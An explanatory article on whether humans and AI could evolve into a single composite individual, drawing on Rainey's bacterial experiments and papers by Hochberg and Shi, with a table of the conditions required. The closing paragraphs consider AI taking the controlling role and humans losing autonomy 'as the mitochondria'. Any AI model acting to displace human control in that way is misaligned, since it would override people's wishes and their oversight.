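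Selection could act on a human and an AI as a pair, without their sharing a body or DNA, if the way they affect each other passed to the next generation. Rainey's 2023 paper says that a child would have to inherit its parents' genes together with a copy of what their AI had learned from interacting with them. A law could ensure this by requiring everyone to have an AI device and pass its contents on to their children. Pairs that worked well together might then leave more descendant pairs.

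An experiment in the same paper shows that a rule imposed from outside can have this effect. Each of its 60 communities contained two bacterial strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Every 48 hours, the experimenters let the 30 communities closest to an even mixture start two new ones each, and discarded the rest. After 35 rounds, both strains were still present. When the experimenters chose the 30 at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over. The bacteria had not evolved to cooperate, though, and the mixture depended on the experimenters' rule. Rainey expects that with enough time, partners would evolve ways of staying together without such a rule.

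Rainey and Michael Hochberg made the wider case in 2025. They open their article, reposted by Bownds (2025) in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, by imagining an AI spread across the world that coordinates people but does not copy itself. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a division of labour in which people would provide reproduction and energy and the AI would be the centre for information.

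According to Rainey's 2026 paper, an AI that persists without reproducing can alter natural selection on humans by changing which people do well, but it does not create human–AI pairs that have offspring. Today's language models broadly fit this description. A true composite lineage could arise if AIs that reproduce and evolve by themselves, the development that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn about, became dependent partners of humans. It could also arise if children reliably inherited AI from their parents. In 2023 Rainey called such a transition "imminently realizable", but according to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey's new paper does not predict that it will happen.

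| Condition for a composite lineage | Situation today |
|---|---|
| AI affects people's survival or number of children | Plausible, for example through its influence on health and the choice of partners |
| Human–AI pairs differ from one another | Partly, because devices store personal histories, but many people use the same models |
| Children inherit an AI shaped by their parents | Only in fragments, such as a parent's old phone, apps or subscriptions |
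| Some pairs leave more descendant pairs because of how they work together | Not shown |
| Neither partner can reproduce without the other | No, because people can have children without AI |

The main thing missing is inheritance. Godfrey-Smith's test requires a child's AI to resemble the parents' AI more than a stranger's, but two children who open accounts with the same chatbot get the same model whoever their parents are. Companies also replace their models every year or so, while a human generation takes 25 years or more. People could move stored memories from an old model to a new one, but they would have to set this up and keep it going for generations.

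Businesses might begin to evolve by natural selection sooner. They vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring. Rainey suggests that this could change if an AI system contained a company's routines, training and decisions, and could be copied to a new site, where it would recruit new staff. The new company would then resemble its parent, and selection could favour the companies that spread best. People would keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the system's routines.

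Such a composite need not be a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human–AI pair could be a single evolutionary individual but still need further organisation to be a single cognitive one. A biological merger would therefore not necessarily fulfil Altman's hope of surviving as a digital mind.

It might not preserve humanity's leading role either. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the complex cell, and Rainey warns that humans could end up as the mitochondria, even though AI came from us. Hochberg says in the institute's release that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But that stability belongs to the whole cell. Although mitochondria have multiplied enormously since they lost their independence, people, unlike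 bacteria, have wishes that such a loss could frustrate.
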